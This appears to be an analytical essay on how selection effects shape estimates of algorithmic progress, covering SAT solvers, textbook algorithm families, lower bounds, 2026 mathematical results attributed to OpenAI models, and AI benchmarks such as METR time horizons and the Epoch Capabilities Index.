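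The periods differ as well. Marques-Silva later compared solvers from 1994 to 2008 on nine problems, and most of the improvement had happened by 2003. At least one solver could finish seven of the problems. Of those seven, the 2008 solver was faster than the better of two 2003 solvers on only two, where its times were lower by about 6% a year. Even on problems chosen to show progress, the rapid gains had mostly stopped before the first of Grace's competitions.

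Measured progress also depends on how hard the problems are. In the competitions, times fell by 24% a year on problems that had initially taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% on those that had taken less than a second. The 1994 solvers failed on five of Marques-Silva's first seven problems, so his data include problems that went from unsolved to solved. Grace left such cases out of her competition averages, because an unfinished run has no time to compare. Her weighting also gave extra influence to problems that solvers had happened to finish unusually fast the first time, which made later progress look smaller.

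Tuning could have had the opposite effect, because the organisers publish the problems after each contest and developers can adjust their solvers to ones that might return. Grace doubts that this mattered much, saying that solvers improved more on randomly generated problems, which are new each time. But her figures don't settle the question, because improvement on random problems was 12% a year at the 25th percentile of solving times and 29% at the 75th, on either side of the 19% for repeated problems. Grace also mentions in a footnote that the organisers may have kept problems that they expected to stay usefully difficult, which would be another kind of selection.

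The contrast is what one would expect if people choose examples for their speed, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Most of the other differences, apart from tuning, also raise the retrospective rate.

Grace's practical advice doesn't depend on that number. She recommends giving more weight to assessments planned before anyone knew the results, to competitions over retrospective studies, and to problems that researchers singled out early. She also advises readers to consider why an author is reporting progress and, in many cases, to treat the estimates as optimistic. She warns that progress may be slower on qualities that are harder to measure, such as the range of situations in which a speech recogniser works.

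She also defends using unrepresentative samples. She argues that a trend that holds across a varied set of problems probably continues outside that set, and that an optimistic sample is still informative about the high end of progress. Her point about the high end seems right, and is useful to anyone asking how fast AI might improve under favourable conditions. The argument from variety is weaker if every problem was included for the same reason. Physics simulation and production planning are very different subjects, but the data on both came from people who wanted to show large gains.

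### Hanson's puzzle

The economist Robin Hanson, who had seen a draft of Grace's report, observed in a 2013 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, improving faster than almost any other useful thing. Algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate, well within a factor of two. Hanson thought this similarity needed explaining. Large companies develop hardware in a coordinated way, while many small groups work on algorithms, mostly in their own specialities, so it would be odd for the two to improve at the same rate by chance.

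Hanson's preferred explanation was that better hardware lets researchers try ideas that previously took too much computation to explore. He later added that people might already know of better algorithms that are only worth using on larger machines. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about linear programming, where more computing power made more advanced algorithms practical.

Selection could also explain why the published rates of algorithmic progress are close to the hardware rate. Suppose that algorithms in ten areas improve by 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 100% a year, while hardware improves by 50%. If people publish a comparison only where algorithms at least match hardware, readers will see 50, 70 and 100%, all within a factor of two of the hardware rate, although the average for all ten areas is 30%. Finding out whether this has happened requires problems chosen without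 regard to how much their algorithms have improved, such as the 113 textbook families in Sherry and Thompson's sample.

Hanson's evidence is consistent with this explanation. Besides Grace's draft, he quoted Grötschel's production-planning example, figures for two other calculations (solving large sets of equations in which most coefficients are zero, and simulating many bodies that attract each other), and a remark about linear programming. According to the remark, gains over about 20 years were evenly divided between algorithms and hardware, with hardware ahead at the time, but it gave no separate figures for the two. The table compares the three cases that came with figures with the broader solver studies. It counts gains in orders of magnitude, so a ratio of 1 means that algorithms and hardware contributed equally.

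| Case | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain from hardware | Ratio of orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse equations, quoted by Hanson | 25 years | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Many-body simulation, quoted by Hanson | 30 years | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 1.4 |
| Production planning, quoted by Hanson | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Linear programming test set, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 1.1 |
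| Mixed-integer problems, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 0.7 |

In the three cases for which Hanson quoted figures, algorithms are ahead by a similar margin. The broader studies give lower ratios, and in one of them hardware is ahead. This would fit a tendency to repeat comparisons in which algorithms are ahead. But Hanson also quoted the even split in linear programming, and six cases, three of them from that field, are far too few to confirm it.

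Algorithmic and hardware progress can also differ greatly in total even when their exponential rates are within a factor of two. While hardware improves a millionfold, an algorithm improving at half that rate improves a thousandfold, and one improving at twice that rate improves a trillionfold.

But selection probably isn't the whole explanation. Hanson predicted that if hardware progress drives algorithmic progress, algorithms that run one step at a time should improve more slowly when the processors they run on do. Something like this happened in linear programming. In Bixby's data for 1988 to 2004, machines improved by 59% a year and algorithms by 66%. In Koch and colleagues' data for 2001 to 2020, the rates were 16% and 12%. The two studies used different problems and methods, and researchers may have been running out of good ideas for linear programs. But a preference for reporting fast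 progress would not by itself make both rates fall.

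## How fast do algorithms improve when the problems are chosen first?

Sherry and Thompson chose their problems before looking at how much each had improved. Just under half of their algorithm families improved little or not at all. For inputs of a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year, and 30% of families improved faster than hardware.

### Building the sample

Sherry and Thompson examined the coursework of 20 leading computer science departments and picked 11 subjects that overlapped most between them, including cryptography, databases, robotics and bioinformatics. For each subject they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s. This gave 57 books, because some subjects had no early textbooks. They used the chapters, subheadings and index entries to decide which problems the textbook authors considered important. They also required at least one research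 paper on each problem, which ruled out teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi. They then searched journals, theses and Wikipedia for better algorithms, including ones missing from the textbooks. The final dataset covers 113 algorithm families and draws on more than 1,137 research papers.

None of these rules depends on how fast a problem's algorithms improved, so a problem with no improvement could still enter the sample if a textbook author thought it worth discussing.

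A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case asymptotic complexity of its family. The worst case is the input of a given size that takes the most steps, and asymptotic complexity describes how that number of steps grows with the size of the input, ignoring constant factors. For example, finding a name in an alphabetical list of n names by reading from the top takes n checks if the name comes last. Repeatedly opening the list in the middle and discarding the half that can't contain the name takes only about log₂ n checks, or roughly 20 for a million names. The second method counts as an improvement, but a program that read from the top twice as fast would not, because its running time would still grow in proportion to n.

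This is a demanding rule. The average family contains eight algorithms, but only 1.44 of them improved on the first one in this sense.

### Two clusters and a gap between mean and median

Sherry and Thompson calculated yearly rates for 110 families, leaving out three whose early and late algorithms they could not compare. Besides the static cluster, they found a second cluster, 14% of the families, that improved by more than 1,000% a year. The remaining families fell in between.

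The fast cluster consists of problems whose first algorithm took exponential time, meaning that the number of steps multiplies with each item added to the input. Later algorithms solved them in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the input size n. For example, the obvious method for arranging items in a search tree to make the average lookup as quick as possible takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to the order of n³, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n. No exact method has done better since, so all of this problem family's measured progress came in 1971.

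These families make the mean almost meaningless. If the fast 14% had improved by 1,000% a year and the others not at all, the mean would be 140% a year, although the typical family barely improved. The real mean is far higher, because a family whose first algorithm takes exponential time can improve at an almost unlimited rate. For an input of 1,000 items, going from 2ⁿ steps to n³ cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 10²⁹². Even spread over 50 years, that is a nearly 700,000-fold improvement each year.

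The median isn't affected by how extreme the fast families are, but it is sensitive to how many static families the sample includes. Just under half are static, so adding about ten more static problems would pull the median down to nearly zero. The same addition would lower the share of families improving faster than hardware at a million items only from 30% to about 28%, so that share is the safer figure to quote.

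| Input size | Share of families beating hardware | Median yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The figures rise with input size because a lower growth rate saves more steps on a larger input. In an earlier draft of the study, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson put the gain in chip speed since 1978 at about 50,000-fold. That is about 32% a year over the 39 years to 2017, when their hardware series ends. If an algorithm family went from n steps to log₂ n over the same 39 years, as in the search for a name, the gain for a list of 1,000 items would be 100-fold, or 13% a year, which is slower than hardware. For a million items it would be 50,000-fold, the same as hardware, and for a billion it would be about 33 million-fold, or 56% a year, which is faster.

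The effect is just as large in real families. For nearest-neighbour search, the problem of finding the stored item most similar to a new one, the total gain is 15-fold with 100 items and about 4 million-fold with 100 million. The median family overtakes hardware only when the input reaches about a trillion items, more than most programs ever handle.

The sample also shows roughly how much overlooking static problems distorts the picture. At a million items, 30% of all families improved faster than hardware. Just over half of the families improved noticeably, and among those the share is nearly 60%. Someone who saw only the improving families would wrongly conclude that the typical algorithm outpaces hardware. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* reports both that around half of the study's families barely improved and that the rest typically kept up with Moore's law or beat it, and a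 forecast that used only the second finding would reintroduce the selection effect.

### Is the sample itself biased?

Choosing problems from textbooks can bias the measured rates of improvement in either direction. Textbook authors like to teach problems that have clever solutions, and may give a problem its own chapter because somebody made a breakthrough on it. This would push the measured rates up. Taking books from every decade helps a little, because some problems were then chosen before their algorithms improved. A stricter test would use only the problems in books from the 1960s and 1970s, and measure only the improvements made afterwards. Textbooks also cover famous problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, and these pull the rates down.

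The starting point is probably a bigger source of exaggeration. The first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method that tries every possibility, and it may never have been a serious option for large inputs. The long-run rate of 39% a year for the largest-sum problem starts from a brute-force method. Its inventor, Ulf Grenander, had a method that took on the order of n² steps within two years, and the rate measured from that method is only 18% a year. The exaggeration is worse in the fast cluster, since nobody could have run an exponential method on a million items. The 1,000% figures are better read as a sign that solving a problem became feasible than as a rate of improvement that anyone experienced.

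Sherry and Thompson count the gain as zero when an algorithm family goes from one exponential algorithm to a better exponential one, because a large input remains out of reach either way. This is sensible for a billion items, but it hides progress on small inputs. For 30 items, an algorithm that takes 2²ⁿ steps needs about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take 36 years at a billion steps a second. One that takes 2ⁿ steps would finish in about a second. Some families in the static cluster may have improved this way.

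The rates in this sample also leave out progress in practical speed. Two decades of better solvers for Boolean satisfiability would barely change them, because the worst case is still so hard. Bixby's 43,000-fold speedup on the production-planning model inspired the claim that algorithms beat Moore's law, but it would add nothing to these rates because it came from better ways of carrying out the simplex algorithm.

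Sherry and Thompson also exclude approximate methods, which are faster but don't guarantee a perfect answer. They therefore don't count a 1989 approximate method for the search-tree problem that takes only on the order of n steps. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) reports that gains from approximation can be many orders of magnitude larger than those from exact algorithms. Excluding approximate methods leaves a serious gap for anyone interested in AI, because neural networks give approximate answers.

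Savings in memory don't count either, though including them might not have made progress look any faster. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) found that nearly 80% of algorithm families had seen no asymptotic improvement in working memory use since their first algorithm.

Textbook selection and brute-force starting points raise the rates, while the exclusion of approximate, heuristic and merely practical gains lowers them. Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases.

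Regrouping the families makes little difference. The earlier draft, in NBER's *SI 2020 IT and Digitization* (2020), the programme of an economics conference, had 128 families and gave rates for 125, of which 13% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The shares improving faster than hardware were 17%, 30% and 45% at the three input sizes, and the medians matched the published ones. Between the draft and the article, Sherry and Thompson began requiring at least one research paper per family and separated comparison sorting from other sorting. The similar results are reassuring, but both versions rely on the same 57 textbooks, so the agreement doesn't show whether textbooks are a fair source.

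### Constant factors

Sherry and Thompson checked the constant factors in 65% of the families and found almost no growth. Only 11% of the papers reported full step counts, so they reconstructed many of the others from pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Counting sort, for instance, takes on the order of n steps, but its pseudocode has four loops that each run through the data, which makes 4n.

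The other 35% of families could well be different. As Sherry and Thompson point out, complicated algorithms may have larger constants and also be harder to count, so the check may have a selection effect of its own. Step counts also don't fully determine running time, since two algorithms with equal counts can run at very different speeds if one keeps fetching data from distant parts of memory.

### Why did nearly half stand still?

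Progress on a problem may stop because its first algorithm was already the best possible, because the problem is very hard, or because few people have worked on it. The reason matters for forecasting because only neglected problems are likely to progress quickly once somebody works on them.

Emily Liu, a student of Thompson's at MIT, used lower bounds to look for the answer. A lower bound is a number of steps that no algorithm for the problem can beat. For example, three items can be in six orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and any method that sorts by comparisons must sometimes use a third. For n items, the same argument gives a minimum on the order of n log n. Merge sort achieves this, so it is asymptotically optimal among methods that sort by comparisons.

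Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, collected lower bounds for 113 algorithm families and concluded that 64% were already optimal. For another 15%, the gap between the best algorithm and the lower bound was smaller than a factor of n. Building a self-balancing search tree, one of the slow families that Sherry and Thompson mention, has not progressed because the standard method matched the lower bound of n log n early on.

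Liu's percentages don't show whether most static families are solved problems, because they cover all 113 families and don't separate out the static ones. Some optimal families had improved enormously. Finding the order that multiplies a chain of matrices in the fewest operations went from exponential time to n log n by the early 1980s, and researchers proved a matching lower bound in the 1990s. Roughly 72 families are optimal by Liu's count, which leaves 41 that are not. If about 52 families are static, at least 11 of them must be optimal and all 52 could be, so the solved share is anywhere from a fifth to 100%.

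Even the lower figure depends on Liu's convention of counting NP-hard problems as having tight bounds. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems, and finding one would also solve a huge class of others in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP. Liu's appendix marks 16 families, including the travelling salesman problem, as NP-hard or NP-complete (a closely related label). It seems more natural to call these hard than solved. Without them, the optimal share of the whole sample drops to about half, and the lower limit for the static families drops to zero.

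Neglect is the hardest explanation to test. For many families, the only lower bound Liu lists is the trivial one, the time needed to read the input. Sometimes an algorithm already matches that bound, so it can't be improved. In other cases, few people have looked for a better bound. Liu also warns that textbook problems are likely to be unusually well studied, so a sample from outside the textbooks would probably contain more neglected problems and fewer with optimal algorithms.

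Liu's evidence is more useful for judging whether past rates can continue. Only four of the 113 families still have room for an exponential improvement, so the jumps that produced the 1,000% cluster can hardly happen again in this sample. The share of families that improved in a given decade fell from 33% in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s. An average over the whole period would overstate the remaining gains from exact algorithms, even if the sample were representative.

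### Old limits that gave way in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results found by its models, which showed that several of the supposed limits were wrong. One of these limits concerned the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its component frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, dates from 1965 and takes on the order of n log n operations. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that a new algorithm broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

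The first improvement lowered the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹³ (Cook, 2026, *Faster Fourier Transform*). For a million samples, ignoring constants, that saves only about three operations in every ten trillion. Cook calls the result amazing but says it has no practical value for now.

A much larger improvement followed on 24 November, when OpenAI proved that the transform needs about n√(log n) operations, and no fewer, in the standard model of linear circuits, where each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. A computer can check a version of the proof written in the formal language Lean. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, points out that earlier proofs of an n log n minimum had all relied on extra restrictions, for example on the size of the constants in the circuit. Six decades without a better growth rate therefore did not prove that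 a better one was impossible.

Users of the transform will notice little difference. Maier calculates that for a million samples, where the logarithm is roughly 20, replacing the logarithm with its square root could cut the operation count by a factor of four to five at most, ignoring constant factors. A factor of 4.5 over the 61 years since 1965 is an improvement of 2.5% a year. The model also leaves out the time spent moving data and reading memory, which is most of the running time in real programs.

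Liu's list of families includes multiplication but not the Fourier transform. In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method for multiplying two n-bit numbers in n log n operations. Harvey recalls in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that this was widely believed to be optimal. OpenAI's model improved on it by lowering the exponent of the logarithm by 2⁻¹⁸², which is far too little to matter for any number that fits in a computer. Harvey still considers it a gigantic advance, because as n grows without limit it outweighs all the improvements since 1971 combined. Under Sherry and Thompson's rule it would count as an improvement, with a yearly rate of essentially zero.

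Despite that belief, Liu had not classed multiplication as closed. The appendix gives only the trivial lower bound for the general problem and an n log n lower bound for a restricted version. A forecaster who relied on proved bounds would have allowed for the 2026 result, but one who relied on expert opinion or the long wait would not have.

About 15% of the bounds in the appendix depend on P ≠ NP or on a stronger conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly satisfiability problems can be solved. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a weaker version of that hypothesis, and therefore the strong version too. Liu had used the strong version to class sequence alignment, the problem of finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another, as optimal at n² steps. That argument no longer holds, though a faster method may not exist. The satisfiability algorithm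 behind the refutation is useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

Matrix multiplication, by contrast, has less room for improvement than many researchers had expected. They thought the work of multiplying two N × N matrices could be reduced almost to N², roughly the effort of writing out the entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the true exponent is 9/4. Liu had listed only the trivial lower bound, which overstated how much algorithms in that family could improve.

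A forecaster can't use these cases to estimate how many of the static families might still improve. Aaronson counts 372 results in OpenAI's October release, but these are only the problems the model solved. Calculating a success rate would also require the list of problems it attempted.

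## Do AI benchmarks favour tasks that improve quickly?

To some extent they do. The founding estimate of algorithmic progress in AI covers only tasks where researchers already agreed that progress had been large. Measurements could still either overstate or understate progress overall, because benchmarks also hide progress when scores approach the maximum, and because AI systems have recently improved quickly on at least one test built from ordinary paid work.

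### Training compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute roughly 15 image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, mostly by retraining open-source versions. Six networks, including AlexNet, held the record for the least compute at some point between 2012 and 2019. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet 44 times less. The 16-month halving time comes from these records.

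Later networks needed less total compute because they made fewer passes through the training images, used less compute per pass, or both. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and used half as much compute on each. GoogLeNet made 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but used about 2.6 times as much compute on each.

The measured gains depend on details of training. AlexNet reached 79.1% accuracy after 90 passes through the training data, but it already had 78.8% after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to a network during training. For the later networks, this often increased the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on final accuracy. Without the change, ShuffleNet's 25-fold gain could have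 been 6- to 12-fold.

They then looked for other tasks to compare with image classification. They wanted tasks hard enough to show that an improvement works at scale, and benchmarks that had long attracted interest and on which people generally agreed that progress had been large. They also needed enough public information to make an estimate. The table lists everything they found.

| Task | Fall in training compute | Period | Halving time |
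|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, AlexNet's accuracy | 44-fold | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Image classification, accuracy of the later ResNet-50 | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation, from the Seq2Seq system to the Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation, from Google's GNMT system to the Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
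| The video game Dota 2 | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

Requiring large progress selects tasks directly on the outcome being measured, so a task with no progress could not enter the table, however important it was. The short periods also exaggerate the rates. If the compute needed for Dota had stayed flat for the next five years, its halving time measured over the whole period would have been about 27 months instead of 25 days. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota figures each come mostly from one research group and belong to a different regime.

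They expected similar rates on other tasks that met their criteria, but thought the same techniques might bring only small gains elsewhere, for example on certain reasoning tasks. They still thought 44-fold was probably too low for image classification, because their measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. They guessed that scaling up an older game-playing method until it matched the first AlphaGo could have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute. Nobody would pay to train such a system, so gains of this kind rarely show up in the data.

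Omitting breakthroughs lowers the estimate and choosing successful tasks raises it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

### Does the rate depend on the difficulty of the target?

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu avoided choosing a single target. For *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, they collected published results for 124 ImageNet models and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from compute, data and date:

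accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. C increases with the logarithm of training compute, and D increases with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both also increase with the year, which represents better methods. In the fitted equation, C rises by 0.159 a year and by 0.154 each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). A year of better methods therefore raised C as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8.

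After resampling the data many times, they report an average halving time of about nine months. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.6 to 25 months, equivalent to a yearly improvement by a factor of 1.4 to 10. The interval includes the 16 months from the AlexNet comparison, so the two studies don't conflict.

Their sample has its own selection effects. They took at most three of the top models from each paper, and left out re-implementations and models that involved automated architecture search. The last rule seems to exclude EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold figure. Like any collection of published models, theirs also contains few of the ideas that failed.

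Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated how the halving time changes with the target accuracy. They counted only the network's first guess, and AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure.

| Target accuracy | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000 |

An old method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so a new method seems to save little. For a target at the limit of what the best models can do, an old method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so the saving becomes enormous. The rate in the 88% row is not a usable rate of progress, and neither are the 1,000% rates of algorithm families that started with exponential-time methods.

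Between 60% and 80%, though, the choice of accuracy target makes only a modest difference. This fits Hernandez and Brown's finding of nearly equal halving times at two levels of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AlexNet's low accuracy partly explains why their halving time is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. But in their own table, the halving time at about AlexNet's accuracy is still less than eight months, so most of the gap must have another cause.

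Hernandez and Brown's method requires an older network that has reached the target. This requirement keeps the method away from the extreme end of the table, but also prevents it from counting new capabilities.

### The life of a benchmark

Benchmark designers usually choose a task that current systems do badly but that seems within reach. Many groups then work on it, scores approach the maximum, and researchers move on to something harder. Hernandez and Brown note that AI took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and seven on ImageNet, but only nine months on the language benchmark GLUE. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks now tend to saturate within one to three years.

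The choice of task probably raises the measured rate of progress, since benchmark designers avoid tasks that look hopeless and developers have little reason to advertise a score of zero. Competition between groups raises it further, partly because they tune their systems to the test. But tuning can also make progress look slower. AlexNet's designers had optimised their network for the accuracy it reached, while later designers were aiming for higher accuracy, so comparing networks at AlexNet's accuracy favoured AlexNet.

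Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and classed 29 as saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, while benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better. Private test questions did not seem to reduce saturation, but that finding is weak because only four benchmarks had them.

Their measure compares the best model on a benchmark with the fifth best:

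saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the gap

If the five leading models score nearly the same, R is close to 0 and saturation is close to 1. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 92% and 90% then give a saturation of about 0.78, which they call high. With the true number of questions, saturation would be practically zero. Only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category when the true number is used, but their ranking hardly changes, so the link with age is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

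The measure also can't reliably distinguish a benchmark that models have solved from one on which they are stuck, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. They note that new kinds of model may start improving scores on a stagnant benchmark again. The difference matters for estimates of progress because excluding a stagnant benchmark may remove evidence of a real lack of progress, while a solved one could no longer register gains anyway.

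The study also cannot show how many benchmarks developers gave up on, because its selection criteria would have excluded most benchmarks that developers tried once and dropped. It started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in at least one of 61 reports by major developers, and kept only those that appeared in five or more. It added widely cited benchmarks from the research literature, but required every benchmark to have a sufficiently current leaderboard.

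Replacing tasks can change the rate too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). As models approached that limit, the estimates became very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

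*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR estimated a much faster rate of progress after it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. The models may really have been improving faster, but because the tasks changed partway through, the series can't by itself show how much of the acceleration came from the change in tasks.

### Do the gains carry over to real work?

Gains on benchmarks would overstate general gains if developers tuned their models to the tests, or if the skills that are easy to test were also the easiest to improve. There is some evidence for both.

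Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared models' scores with what their general ability would predict. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues call this weak evidence that laboratories optimise for different things. The scores alone don't show whether a model was trained to be good at coding or to do well on a coding test.

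The evidence is stronger for skills that are easy to test. Developers have made large gains in mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update included tasks that need more judgement, and that models remained weaker on them than on coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

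Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested whether AI could automate the organisation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded "not yet". Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, including the two that led its index of general capability, and again none met the standard it expects of employees. These results show that the best scores don't guarantee competent work, but a pass mark doesn't measure how fast the models are improving at it.

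Progress on the Remote Labor Index counts against the idea that AI improves only on convenient tests. The index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures the share of results at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index is unlike a test chosen because AI was already improving on it, since there was almost no progress to select for when it appeared.

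The index is less useful as a measure of how fast AI improves at work in general. The 41.3% comes from one model running at high effort, and Anthropic's table lists about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers could also see the index and work towards it. Choosing to cite it is also a selection effect, because a work benchmark that had stayed at 2.5% would be a less attractive example.

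None of these scores measures algorithmic efficiency, because a score can also rise when developers use more compute, either in training or while the model works on the task. Erdil and Besiroglu compare pairs of well-known image models and attribute 25% to 71% of the improvement in accuracy, depending on the pair, to better algorithms and the rest to more compute and data. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for leading language models, and efficiency grows threefold, then effective compute grows 15-fold, and algorithms account for about 40% of that growth, measured in doublings.

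### Stitching benchmarks together

If every benchmark saturates within a few years, no single one can show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to repair this by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then raises the score a lot.

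Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

Raw scores are also a poor guide to the speed of progress, because under this equation steady progress looks slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If the Remote Labor Index followed this curve, equal steps in capability would take the score from 2.5% to 12%, then 41%, 79% and 95%.

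To get from capability to algorithmic progress, they add a second equation:

C_m = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data (unlike in the first equation, where it labels the benchmark), and k for how much capability rises with extra compute. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each containing four models of different sizes built with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

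The range is 1 to 50, or from no progress to a halving time of about two months. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Two of the Llama generations imply yearly factors of 4 and 5, and the third implies 20. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to drop it. Using the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Neither version allows k to change over time.

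One objection is that the capability scale has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much. This is a serious problem for claims that capability has doubled, but less serious for the sixfold estimate, because stretching the whole scale evenly would change b and k by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. An uneven stretch would still affect the estimate, since k comes from Llama models and the yearly rise in b comes from more capable ones.

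Stitching also can't correct for how people chose the benchmarks. Suppose models improve by one unit a year at mathematics and coding, but by only 0.3 units at work that is hard to mark. If all 38 benchmarks test mathematics and coding, the fitted trend will be about one unit a year, and adding more similar benchmarks won't change that. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weighting is also partly arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

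Gaps in the data add to this, because an efficiency estimate needs both a model's capability score and its training compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index is Epoch AI's public version of the method. A comment under its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explained that Epoch AI prioritises testing leading models, so coverage of smaller ones is patchier. Training compute figures are also scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

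### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its 2026 revision

The public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering and are especially good at questions with checkable answers. If the index contains too many such questions, part of the acceleration may come from the choice of benchmarks.

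Separate scores for different kinds of task show some of the differences that a single index obscures. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates scores for scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks (in which a model acts on its own over many steps), fluid intelligence, and older question-answering tests. By the summer of 2026, models had passed every group of humans on the scientific axis, but they were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks, and human experts still led on fluid intelligence. The dates at which models reached these levels are uncertain because four of the ten runs of the analysis settled on a second solution that shifts them by months or years.

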